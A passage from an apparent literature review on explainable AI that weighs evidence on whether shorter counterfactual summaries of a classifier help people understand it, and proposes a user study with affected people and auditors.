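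### Is a shorter summary easier to understand?

The GLANCE study gives some evidence that technically trained people like a short summary when it also performs well. There is much less evidence that shortening a summary helps anyone understand the classifier. Warren and colleagues came closest to testing this by reducing the number of different explanations, but the effect on people's predictions was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither team varied a summary's length while keeping its coverage and cost the same.

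Simplicity may also depend on more than length. In two experiments in the 2024 thesis, with 213 and 313 participants, people generally preferred simple explanations, but this depended on factors such as how probable the explanation was and whether it concerned causes or effects. In later experiments, people understood changes to categories more readily than changes to numbers. Counting actions doesn't capture this difference, since "find a job" and "raise monthly income by 2,276" each count as one action. It is reasonable to limit a summary's size, but a summary of four actions isn't necessarily clearer than one of six.

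Furman and colleagues compared local, group and global methods on the same classifiers in CEL, but only with computed measures. No one seems to have run the equivalent test with people. Warren and colleagues' participants had no stake in the predictions, and the bias-detection studies compared global summaries with averaged local counterfactuals or with other global summaries.

In the missing test, researchers would give affected people and auditors both local and global explanations of one classifier. They would check whether affected people could choose a change that they could make and that would alter the classifier's decision. They would also check whether auditors could describe how the classifier treats different groups, including cases where it treats them equally. Asking either group only which explanation they preferred would not show which one helped them do these tasks.
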